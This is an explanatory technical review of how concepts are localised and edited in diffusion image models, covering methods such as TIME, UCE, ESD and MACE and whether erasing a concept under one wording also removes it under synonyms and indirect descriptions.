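In a human study of LocoGen, five people rated 132 before-and-after pairs of pictures from the first four models in the table. A rating of 1 out of 5 meant that the concept was still fully there. Of all the ratings, 92.58% were above 1, but that includes very slight changes. Ratings of at least 4 were much rarer for styles (37.50%) than for objects (62.22%) and facts (86.67%). The chosen layers clearly influence an artist's style, but they often don't account for all of it.

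LocoGen's small groups of layers are compatible with the wide spread that tracing found in the Stable Diffusion models, because a style could enter at a few layers and then be visible in the activations of many. If layers 8 and 9 supplied most of a style, for example, the style would disappear without them, but copying in activations from a clean run at later layers that process the picture could still restore it.

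In DeepFloyd, the layers that carry a concept varied even between two artists or two heads of state, so they might also differ between two names for the same thing. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared different concepts. Finding the layers also didn't make DeepFloyd easy to edit. When the team changed the key and value matrices in those layers to redirect the last token of the subject, the model produced meaningless pictures. They suspect that T5 had spread the information over too many tokens.

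In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they narrowed the search from layers to individual neurons, meaning single entries in the keys and values. They compared prompts with and without an artist's name and ranked the neurons by how strongly their activations differed. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the chosen layers weakened the style. Switching off more weakened it further but also made the pictures worse, probably because the same neurons affect other things. The ranking used only the text embedding at the last token of the artist's name, so a description of the artist might depend on other neurons.

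### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers need a different approach, because many of them have no separate cross-attention layers. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three diffusion transformers in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and receives T5 text embeddings through cross-attention. SANA has 10 blocks and uses a small language model as its text encoder. FLUX has 57 blocks with joint attention for text and image.

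Instead of trying out groups of blocks, they calculate how much each text token adds to the picture in each block. For text token j and image token i, this contribution is:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2$$

Each block runs H attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In head h, attn is the attention weight from image token i to text token j, v is the text token's value, and W_o is the matrix that turns the head's result into an update to the image token. The double bars denote the length of the combined update. A text token with a large weight can therefore contribute little if its value is small.

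For a target such as Batman, Zarei and colleagues average this number over all image tokens, several prompts and several samples of starting noise. They count only the prompt tokens that name the target, and select the K blocks with the highest totals. To check the selection, they give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks still receive "the Batman walking through a desert". They use a vision-language model to check whether Batman is in the picture. For artists, they use a separate measure of style similarity.

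The test set covers 1,108 artists' styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks, 40 animals and 50 kinds of sensitive content. The selected blocks were mostly the same few for all targets in SANA but varied more in PixArt-α, although some blocks came up often. Replacing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style typically needed six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12.

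In FLUX, replacing the prompt in the selected blocks removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more reliably than animals. Zarei and colleagues infer that information about animals is spread over more blocks. This would fit the idea that common concepts have less compact representations than named individuals. But the difference could also come from the scoring, because a small change to the face can make Albert Einstein unrecognisable, while a black panther can change a great deal and still be a black panther. The same disturbance would then lower the score for celebrities more than for animals, even if the model represented both in the same way.

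The attention score is also only an approximate guide to the most important blocks. For styles in PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared it with a slower search that tried every group of six neighbouring blocks. Using the blocks selected by the search lowered style similarity from 0.8481 to 0.7669, while using those selected by the attention score lowered it to 0.7781. The score ignores information about the target that is carried by other tokens. In models with T5, for example, the words around "Batman" can also contain information about him.

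Even so, the selected blocks are useful for erasure. In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues erased the styles of 30 artists by retraining only five of the 28 blocks. This worked about as well as retraining all of them and did less damage to other styles. The result is good evidence that five blocks are enough, but testing whether these particular five are needed would require a comparison with five others.

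### Sites for one wording

All of these searches used a single name for each concept. Basu and colleagues traced "tv" but not "television", and "handbag" but not "purse". The LocoGen experiments searched for Snoopy and Van Gogh by name, and the attention score in diffusion transformers depends on the tokens of the name. None of the four studies repeated its localisation with a synonym, so each site they report is known only for the wording tested, though it may well be the same for other wordings.

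Copying activations between two wordings would be a weak test of whether they share an internal representation. If researchers inserted a state from a "car" run into a corrupted "automobile" run, a car would probably appear whether or not "automobile" normally leads to that state, because the inserted state already represents a car.

LocoGen could better test whether "car" and "automobile" depend on the same layers. Researchers would first find the layers that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs to draw a car when prompted with "car". They would then give those layers a neutral prompt and give all the others "automobile". If the model still drew a car, the two words would depend at least partly on different layers. If it didn't, both would depend on the same layers, and researchers would then compare the two words' keys and values there.

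## How edits work, and why they can be tied to one wording

Most edits change part of the model so that a concept's name produces a different picture. That part may be a single word's vector, the text encoder's weights, the matrices that feed the prompt into the U-Net, or other U-Net layers. Whether the edit also affects a synonym depends largely on how similarly the model represents the two wordings at the point of the edit.

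### Changing the vector of one word

The smallest edit changes one entry in the text encoder's lookup table. He, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Minimal, Local, and Robust*, call this method EmbEdit. To make "bear" produce polar bears, they run the text encoder on a prompt with "bear" and the same prompt with "polar bear". They then adjust the table's vector for "bear" to bring the first output closer to the second, usually stopping when the squared difference has fallen to 20% or 30% of its initial value. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this changes 768 numbers and no other weights.

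A prompt without the edited token therefore goes through exactly the same computation as before. If someone used EmbEdit to turn "car" into a bicycle, "automobile" would still produce a car. This would happen whether the model merges its representations of the two words immediately after the lookup table or keeps them separate up to the last layer, so we can't infer from this result which of the two the model does.

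The edit also affects prompts about other things if they contain the edited token. "Ice cream" is more than one token, so He and colleagues changed the vectors for both "ice" and "cream" to make strawberry the default flavour. Afterwards, "a bucket of ice" took on the strawberry colour too. An edit of "car" could affect "cable car" in the same way.

Yet EmbEdit scores well on generality. On the benchmark of Orgad and colleagues, it reached 82.74% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 69.93% for TIME, which changes the cross-attention layers. The test prompts help explain this. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024), an earlier version of the work, lists five generality prompts for "bear", such as "a bear on beach" and "cubist bear". All five contain the edited word, so none tests a synonym.

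The benchmark can penalise an edit for also affecting a near-synonym. When the edit makes the model draw a wooden plinth for "plinth", "pedestal" is one of the prompts whose images should not change. If the edited model draws a wooden pedestal, He and colleagues count it as a failure of specificity.

### Changing the key and value matrices

TIME, the method of Orgad and colleagues, changes the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. It starts from two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", and pairs each token in the first with the same token in the second. The vector for "roses" in the second prompt contains information about "blue". TIME recalculates the matrices so that "roses" in the first prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as "roses" in the second did before the edit. This requires no training on images and takes about 0.4 seconds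 for all 16 cross-attention layers.

The simplest version has one matrix W and one target vector c. Let v* be the output that c should have after the edit, such as the original output for "bicycle" when the target is "car". The new matrix W′ minimises

$$\lVert W'c - v^* \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how far the target still is from the desired output. The second adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and λ sets how heavily they count. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W′ is zero:

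$$(W'c - v^*)\,c^{\top} + \lambda (W' - W) = 0$$

Solving this for W′ gives

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^{\top}}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

The effect on any other vector c′ follows directly:

$$W'c' = Wc' + \frac{c \cdot c'}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda}\,(v^* - Wc)$$

The bracket v* − Wc is the change intended for the target, and the fraction in front of it is the share of that change c′ receives. This share depends only on the lengths of c and c′, the angle between them, and λ.

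Suppose that all vectors have length one and λ is 0.1. The target receives 1/1.1, or 91%, of the intended change. A synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.9 receives 82%, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.3 receives 27%. If the picture switched from a car to a bicycle only once the change reached 85%, both synonyms would still produce a car. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A real U-Net has many such matrices, and the picture doesn't change in proportion to their outputs.

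Changing λ scales all the shares by the same factor, so it doesn't favour the synonym over other concepts. With λ at 1, the three shares fall to 50%, 45% and 15%. This is a problem when a synonym is hardly closer to the target than a different concept. The distances that Xue and colleagues measured from "dog" correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.917 for "pooch" and 0.912 for "cat". If the vectors that reach the matrices had the same angles, a simple edit of "dog" with λ at 0.1 would give both words about 83% of the change, and no value of λ would include "pooch" but leave out "cat".

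The right λ also depends on the model. He and colleagues found that TIME's default of 0.1 failed completely in SDXL, and that 50 worked best among the values they tried. This is possibly because λ matters only relative to the squared length of the vectors, which can differ between models.

An edit to these matrices can miss a synonym even when the unedited model treats the two words identically from that layer onwards. Suppose "car" and "automobile" have unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3, and W maps the difference between them to zero. Both words then have the same output, so no later computation in the layer can distinguish them. An edit aimed at "car" still gives it 91% of the change and "automobile" only 27%, because the term added to W doesn't map that difference to zero. The edit has separated two words that the original matrix merged. The miss therefore comes from where the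 edit acts, and it doesn't show whether the model stored the concept twice.

The full TIME method sums the first term over all the tokens of the source prompt and uses several variants of the prompts. The share of the change that another word receives therefore depends on its similarity to the vectors for all of these tokens, including words such as "a" and "of".

### Protecting other concepts and adding synonyms

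TIME's penalty on changes to the matrix doesn't distinguish between concepts. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the user list the concepts that should stay the same. Their method, UCE, minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert_2^2$$

E contains the vectors of the concepts to edit, and P contains those of the concepts to protect. For each edited concept, v_i* is the desired output. For an artist's style it could be the original output for "art", and for sexual content the output for an empty prompt. The solution has a closed form, so it requires no training:

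$$W' = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} W c_j c_j^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole embedding space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues add one protective term along each coordinate axis. UCE becomes TIME when P contains only these terms, each weighted by λ. When a name has several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the target with the last token of the replacement.

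A protected concept can shield a synonym of the target. Suppose that the vectors for "car" and "automobile" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, those for "car" and "truck" 0.8, and those for "automobile" and "truck" 0.9. All have length one, and the terms along the axes have a weight of 0.1. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that "car" and "automobile" have the same output before the edit, so both need the same change. The UCE solution then gives each word the following share of that change:

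| Edited | Protected | Share for "car" | Share for "automobile" | Share for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | None | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| Car | Truck | 81% | 47% | 14% |
| Car and automobile | None | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Car and automobile | Truck | 91% | 79% | 24% |

These figures are again illustrative. Protecting "truck" forces the edit to rely on the part of the "car" vector that "truck" doesn't share. "Automobile" has less of that part, so its share falls by 35 percentage points, while the share for "car" falls by only 10. Adding "automobile" as a second target raises its share back to 79% but leaves "truck" somewhat less well protected. The original matrix is the same in all four rows, so whether the edit misses "automobile" depends here only on the lists of target and protected words.

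Protecting a synonym can also weaken the edit more directly. If someone protected "automobile" instead of "truck", "automobile" would receive only 22.5% of the change. A long list that nobody has checked for synonyms could contain such an entry.

There are good reasons to protect a long list of concepts, however. Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of some of 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and protected the rest. The CLIP-Score, which measures how well pictures match ordinary captions, fell only slightly with 100 artists erased, from 31.32 to 30.08, but fell to 21.06 with 500 erased. In a separate test that erased ten artists, they had to protect at least 500 others to leave the remaining styles almost unchanged.

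The edits that erased objects didn't include a list of concepts to protect. Across ten ImageNet categories, the share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the erased category fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average. Accuracy for the other nine categories was 79.8%, slightly higher than before. So an edit doesn't always need such a list to leave other objects alone, at least when those objects are as different as a church and a golf ball.

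Researchers still use this approach. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE as a baseline and describes it as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. *Empty SPACE* (2026) still separates edited concepts from protected ones, but computes the new matrix in repeated steps that make it sparse, with many entries equal to zero. The formula is harder to apply to FLUX.1, where the text embeddings change from block to block along with the picture, so a fixed vector for "car" would describe only the input to the first block.

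### Changing the text encoder

DiffQuickFix, which Basu and colleagues applied to the text encoder's first self-attention layer, solves the same equation as TIME. It uses the vector that the layer's attention operation produces at the subject's last token, rather than a finished text embedding. How much of an edit to "car" carries over to "automobile" therefore depends on how similar the two words' vectors are in that first layer.

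ReFACT changes a feed-forward layer further along. Arad and colleagues use layer 7 of the encoder to edit people's roles and objects' appearance, and layer 9 for the benchmark of Orgad and colleagues. They treat the layer's second matrix as a store of key-value pairs. The key k* is the layer's internal vector at the last token of a subject, such as "The President of the United States", and the matrix turns it into a value that influences the rest of the encoding.

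To find a new value v*, they optimise a vector in place of the layer's output. The aim is to bring the end marker of the edited prompt close to that of the target prompt, "Joe Biden", and away from those of other texts, including "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions. They then change the matrix so that k* gives exactly v*. For another key k′, the result is

$$W'k' = Wk' + \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k'}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v^* - Wk_*)$$

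The fraction plays the same role as in TIME, but the matrix C changes how it measures similarity. Arad and colleagues calculated C from the keys of a large sample of Wikipedia text. The inverse of C gives less weight to directions that many keys have in common, so two keys count as similar mainly if they share less common directions.

They also average k* over several prompts, such as "An image of the President of the United States". This makes the edit depend less on the surrounding sentence, but all the prompts contain the same name. The edit can still affect another name if that name's key is similar enough. For example, after an edit that replaced "Canada's Prime Minister" with Beyoncé, prompts with the abbreviation "PM" also produced pictures of her.

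EMCID spreads the edit over several feed-forward layers, by default those in every layer of the text encoder except the last. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to edit up to 1,000 concepts at once in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It first looks for a new value for each concept, as ReFACT does, but also requires the U-Net to predict nearly the same noise for the edited prompt as for the replacement. It then recalculates the matrices with an objective similar to UCE's, in which one sum covers the edits and the other protects existing keys and values.

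EMCID takes its protected keys from a large collection of image captions, so nobody has to list them. If many captions contain "automobile", the protective sum includes many keys for that word and pulls its output back towards the original. The edit could then affect a frequent synonym less than a rare one, even if the model has only one representation of a car. Xiong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they scored their edits separately on the original names and on aliases.

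Xiong and colleagues also used EMCID to fix names that the model drew incorrectly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw a junco, a small North American bird, but not when the prompt calls it a "snowbird". They collected 140 such aliases of ImageNet categories and edited the model to treat each one like the more familiar name. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average confidence in the correct category rose by 0.57 on simple prompts and by 0.35 on more varied ones. UCE failed at this task and severely damaged the model's pictures.

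After such an edit, both "junco" and "snowbird" produce the bird, but the edit doesn't change the U-Net or give it a second representation of a junco. The text encoder now maps "snowbird" to something the U-Net could already draw. Erasing "junco" could work the same way, by redirecting that name while "snowbird" still produces the bird.

### Fine-tuning the image network

Other methods train the image network until it no longer draws the target. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced one called ESD, or Erased Stable Diffusion, which needs only the target's name. It is meant to make a picture x less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept c:

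$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and η for the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c)/P(x), and both of these probabilities correspond to noise predictions that the original model can make, one with the prompt and one without it. The new model should therefore predict

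$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The part in brackets is what the name adds to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance enlarges this part, whereas ESD reverses its sign. Written as a squared error, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

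At each training step, the model being trained generates a partly denoised picture from the name of the target concept. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the two predictions in the training target. In the main experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, training took 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

The loss contains only the wording used for the edit. If the target is "car", the loss has no term for "automobile". Whether the change carries over depends on which weights the training adjusts and what input those weights receive for each word.

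Gandikota and colleagues compared two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. They recommend ESD-x for erasing an artist's style because it removes the style mainly when the prompt contains the artist's name. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, parts of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for objects and for sexual content, which can appear without an explicit request.

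To illustrate the difference, they compared two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was present, while self-attention contributed in both cases. This suggests that some layers process a car in much the same way however the prompt refers to it. But the comparison covers only two pictures, and it shows where the layers contribute, not whether their internal state is the same for both.

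Training such layers might carry over further to other wordings. A small training step on one input c changes a linear layer's output for another input c′ in proportion to c · c′, the same product as in the formula for TIME. In layers that process the picture, the inputs are features of a half-finished image. If "car" and "automobile" produce nearly identical features at that point, a step that suppresses one should also suppress the other. The partly denoised pictures of cars that ESD trains on may help, since they already look like cars whichever word the prompt contains.

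But the features for "car" and "automobile" may still differ. Cross-attention adds information from the prompt at every denoising step, and later layers can respond to any difference between the two words. Training can then lower the loss by changing only the response to "car". An ESD-x edit is even more likely to be tied to the name, because the layers it trains take the text embeddings as direct input.

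When fine-tuning does carry over, the cause may be general damage to similar objects. In Gandikota and colleagues' ten-category test of object erasure, ESD-u reduced accuracy for the erased categories from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also reduced accuracy for the others from 78.2% to 63.2%. Their paper gives conflicting descriptions of which layers ESD-u trains, so these figures are weak evidence about the choice of layers. They do show that an edit can be both too broad and incomplete. After "church" was erased, 54.2% of the pictures still counted as churches, because the crosses and tinted windows had disappeared but the buildings remained.

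## What happens to other wordings after an edit

When researchers erase a concept using one wording, prompts with other wordings usually produce it less often too, but the drop is often smaller. The size of the difference depends on the method, even when methods are tested on the same original model with the same synonyms. Some tests use words that aren't true synonyms, or classifiers that work poorly on the pictures an edited model produces.

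### Paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower and Van Gogh

Gandikota and colleagues ran an early test with ESD-x, the version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers. They made five edited models, each by erasing a different description of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", "The metallic lacework giant of Paris" or "Famous Tower in Paris". They generated 100 pictures from prompts that named the tower, such as "People biking towards the Eiffel Tower". The tower appeared in 79 of the unedited model's pictures and in 38 on average after the edits. They also erased the usual name and tested the descriptions, and they report similar results without giving figures.

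They conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a prompt and doesn't overfit to its words. This is somewhat surprising for ESD-x, which should be the version more closely tied to the erased wording. The training pictures may explain it, because "A famous landmark of Paris" probably produces the Eiffel Tower much of the time. Training could then suppress features of the tower as well as the phrase.

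But nearly half of the towers remained, and the results may have varied widely among the five models. The average would be about the same if two edits had removed the tower completely and the other three had left it in about 63 pictures each. "Famous Tower in Paris" also shares the word "Tower" with "Eiffel Tower". Without a test on another landmark, such as Big Ben, it's unclear whether the edits weakened the models' ability to draw the Eiffel Tower in particular or landmarks in general.

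Basu and colleagues tried reworded prompts on two DiffQuickFix edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one that erased Van Gogh's style and one that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal. The edits usually still worked on misspellings, such as "van gog", and descriptions, such as "Dutch artist with one ear". However, "Starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style, and prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. Their evidence is example pictures, without success rates.

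Basu and colleagues point out that "Starry night painting" shares no tokens with "Van Gogh". "Dutch artist with one ear" doesn't either, so shared tokens can't explain why the edit worked for one and not the other. Perhaps the unedited model rarely painted like Van Gogh when given the description. Xue and colleagues similarly found that unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 seldom drew celebrities from a description.

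The two failures can also be explained without a second representation. "Starry Night" is the title of one painting, and in a separate experiment Gandikota and colleagues erased only that painting from Stable Diffusion, with hardly any effect on Van Gogh's style. The title may therefore draw on what the model learned about that one painting. The Eiffel Tower probably appears in images of Paris because so many photographs of the city include it.

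### Ten objects and their synonyms

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their paper *MACE*. They used the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and chose three synonyms for each. They erased one category at a time with each method they compared, then generated 200 pictures each for the erased name, its three synonyms and the other nine categories. The prompt was always "a photo of the" followed by the word. They used CLIP to classify the results.

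The comparison included UCE, both versions of ESD and the method of Kumari and colleagues. It also included Forget-Me-Not, which lowers the attention weights of the target's tokens, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each picture away from the target during generation without changing the model's weights. MACE, the new method, first changes the key and value matrices so that the words around the target no longer contribute traces of it. It then trains small additional matrices to suppress the target's own tokens, and it doesn't need a list of synonyms.

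The table gives the averages across the ten categories. The "left" columns divide each score by the unedited model's score for the same words.

| Method | Target (%) | Synonyms (%) | Target left (%) | Synonyms left (%) | Other categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63 | 83.64 | 100 | 100 | 98.63 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 98.34 | 83.38 | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96 | 82.56 | 98 | 99 | 96.73 |
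| Safe Latent Diffusion | 84.14 | 67.35 | 85 | 81 | 98.54 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 31.61 | 27 | 38 | 97.32 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 19 | 19 | 86.76 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 14 | 28 | 98.45 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 9 | 13 | 97.35 |

Forget-Me-Not and the method of Kumari and colleagues hardly affected the target, so we can't tell from their synonym scores whether an edit carries over to synonyms. Among the methods that removed most of the targets, UCE left synonyms with about twice as large a share of their original score as the target. The gap was much smaller with MACE.

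Because the synonyms started with lower scores, the raw figures make ESD-u look more effective on them than on the name it erased. Dividing by the unedited scores shows that it weakened both equally. ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers, left a larger gap between the two. This fits the idea that layers further from the prompt respond more similarly to different wordings. But ESD-u also lowered the scores of the other categories by about 12 percentage points, so general damage to the model may explain some of its success with synonyms.

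The published figures may be averages of CLIP's confidence in the target category. They are probably not the percentage of pictures that CLIP assigned to that category, because with 200 pictures that percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, and most of the figures aren't. If they are averages, a score of 50% could mean that half of the pictures clearly showed the object or that CLIP's confidence was about 50% for every picture.

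### From "automobile" to "car"

The averages conceal large differences between categories. The next table gives the results of UCE and MACE for seven of them.

| Target | Synonyms | Synonyms before editing (%) | UCE: target (%) | UCE: synonyms (%) | MACE: target (%) | MACE: synonyms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | car, vehicle, motorcar | 75.91 | 4.73 | 37.25 | 6.97 | 14.22 |
| Truck | lorry, rig, hauler | 95.00 | 20.58 | 50.00 | 7.29 | 9.38 |
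| Ship | vessel, boat, watercraft | 64.16 | 6.13 | 21.44 | 8.58 | 14.40 |
| Horse | equine, steed, mount | 45.74 | 4.66 | 12.70 | 4.89 | 7.85 |
| Frog | amphibian, anuran, tadpole | 92.04 | 20.86 | 18.50 | 11.45 | 13.08 |
| Dog | canine, pooch, hound | 98.25 | 13.22 | 14.63 | 11.07 | 10.86 |
| Cat | feline, kitty, housecat | 99.05 | 2.35 | 2.58 | 2.22 | 3.91 |

UCE almost eliminated automobiles when the prompt used the erased name, but the synonyms kept about half of their original score. "Vehicle" may explain some of this, because it is a broader word that can also refer to a bus or a bicycle. Lu and colleagues report only the average for the three synonyms, so we can't check "vehicle" separately, but the averages limit how much it can explain.

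UCE's edit probably missed at least one true synonym of "automobile", though separate scores for "car", "motorcar" and "vehicle" would be needed to confirm it. Before the edit, the three scores add up to about 228 percentage points. If "car" and "motorcar" were originally as good as "automobile", at 95.75% each, "vehicle" can only have scored about 36%. After the edit, the total is about 112 points, so unless the edit made "vehicle" produce more cars than before, "car" and "motorcar" must still have averaged about 38%. For them to have averaged 6%, nearly the same as "automobile", "vehicle" would have had to rise from about 36% to 100%.

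The unedited model responded to "rig" and "anuran" much as intended, so neither word is a good reason to dismiss the results, even though "rig" can also mean an oil platform and few people call a frog an "anuran". The three truck words averaged 95.00% in the unedited model, so "rig" must have scored at least 85%, even if the other two scored 100%. The same kind of arithmetic shows that "anuran" scored at least 76%.

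"Vessel" and "mount" are more doubtful, because a vessel can be a bowl and a mount can be a mountain. The unedited scores for the ship and horse synonyms were only 64.16% and 45.74%, so at least one word in each group often failed before any edit. Such words make an edit look more general than it is, because their low scores count as successful erasure. After UCE's edit, for example, the horse synonyms scored 12.70%, which is still 28% of their original score, compared with 5% for "horse". Dividing by the original score is an imperfect correction. If CLIP had to choose one of the ten categories for every picture, the horse score might stay at a few per cent even if no picture showed a horse, and dividing by a low original score exaggerates that remainder.

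Cats provide the best evidence that an edit can carry over to other wordings. All three synonyms worked almost perfectly before the edit, and UCE reduced their average to 2.58%. With an average that low, none of them can have scored above 8%, so the edit must have affected even "feline", which shares no obvious part of its spelling with "cat". The other nine categories still averaged 98.02%, so the edit didn't simply damage everything.

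In the distances that Xue and colleagues measured, "pooch" was hardly closer to "dog" than "cat" was, which suggested that editing "dog" would affect both about equally. But in this test of UCE, "pooch" must have fallen from at least 94% to at most 44%, while "cat" must have been at least 88% after the edit. The vectors that cross-attention receives at each position may be arranged quite differently from the single vectors in the distance comparison.

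The truck results show most clearly that a synonym can survive an edit without being stored separately. UCE left the truck synonyms at 50.00%, while MACE reduced them to 9.38%. Both methods started from the same model and used no synonyms as targets. If "lorry", "rig" and "hauler" had representations completely separate from the one for "truck", an edit aimed only at "truck" should have missed them with either method. MACE probably didn't reach them just by being broader, since its edit left the other categories at 98.38% on average, and automobiles at no less than 85%. The simpler explanation is that the synonyms and "truck" have a shared or strongly overlapping representation, which UCE's edit only partly covered.

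MACE's treatment of the surrounding words may explain the difference. In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the final end marker, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew a puppy. If the vectors after "truck" and "lorry" are more alike than the vectors for the words themselves, an edit that includes the later positions would carry over better from one word to the other. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation on synonyms, and MACE differs from UCE in several other ways.

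### Compound phrases and narrower concepts

An edit can fail even on prompts that contain the word used to make it, if the rest of the phrase changes. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) combined 79 common objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". Each object had 64 prompts, including its plain name, for a total of 5,056. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 from each model. They tested UCE, MACE, ESD and three other erasure methods, RECE, SPM and AdvUnlearn.

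They also erased broader categories, such as "vehicle", then tested narrower concepts, such as "car" and "red car". They used CLIP to check whether the picture still showed the broader category. The table gives the CLIP scores for both tests.

| Method | Erased object, with and without attributes (%) | Narrower concepts after erasing "vehicle" (%) | After erasing "food" (%) | After erasing "kitchen" (%) |
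|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.70 | 95.65 | 94.31 | 94.52 |
| UCE | 30.00 | 94.19 | 89.83 | 63.12 |
| RECE | 23.08 | 95.39 | 93.83 | 62.25 |
| MACE | 28.68 | 91.55 | 88.01 | 58.87 |
| SPM | 34.44 | 94.82 | 87.93 | 65.70 |
| ESD | 32.80 | 94.00 | 90.10 | 66.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.70 | 93.20 | 89.70 | 64.90 |

After an edit erased a single object, the object still appeared for roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts. The scores were higher for phrases further from the erased name. In one example, all the edits suppressed "bird" but not "red bird". This is probably because "red" changes the vector at "bird", and the edit fits the new vector less well. The model is unlikely to store red birds separately from other birds. If an edit can miss its own target word because the vector is different, it can miss "automobile" for the same reason.

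MACE scored 28.68% here, much worse than the 10.53% in its own synonym test. The two studies used different objects and scoring, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that varied sentences matter at least as much as varied synonyms.

Saha and colleagues also tried erasing all 63 compound phrases for an object. When they erased the phrases all at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing them one after another worked better, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. Both procedures covered the same phrases, so the difference must come from how the edits were applied. Perhaps the small changes from successive edits add up, whereas a single combined edit is a compromise between the changes needed for each phrase.

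The results for broader categories look the most dramatic. Erasing "vehicle" left cars and other vehicles almost as common as before with every method. But "car" names a narrower concept and isn't another wording for "vehicle", and the model can easily learn what a car looks like without using any general representation of vehicles. The result is a serious problem for someone who wants to block a whole category with one word, but it's not evidence that the model has several representations of a car.

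"Kitchen" is an even stranger category because it names a room rather than a kind of object. The prompts asked for things found in kitchens, such as forks and bowls. Their lower scores after the erasure could mean that these objects disappeared, or that CLIP no longer matched a fork to "kitchen" when there was no kitchen in the background.

### Indirect descriptions

The benchmark *EMMA* (2025) extends the tests to prompts that avoid the target's name. It covers 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of harmful content. ChatGPT supplied ten variants for each object, including synonyms and nicknames, and wrote one short and one longer description of each concept. The benchmark tested ESD, UCE, MACE and the method of Kumari and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1. None of the five methods could fully remove a concept,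 and erased concepts often reappeared when prompts described them indirectly.

To check that the descriptions were understandable, four native English speakers read 94 of them and chose the intended concept from five options, two of which were visually similar to it. The readers chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. They recognised every object and logo, but only 80% of the artists' styles. The longer descriptions helped only for harmful content, where the share of correct answers rose from 79% to 89%.

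A description that is clear to people may not produce the intended image even before the model is edited, as with the celebrities Xue and colleagues tested. In that case, a low score for the description after an edit is weak evidence that the edit carried over to it.

A long description of an object or logo can specify details such as shapes, colours and lettering, so an edited model could approximate it without retaining any representation of the concept. If an erased concept returns more readily for a long description than for a short one, the extra detail alone may explain the difference.

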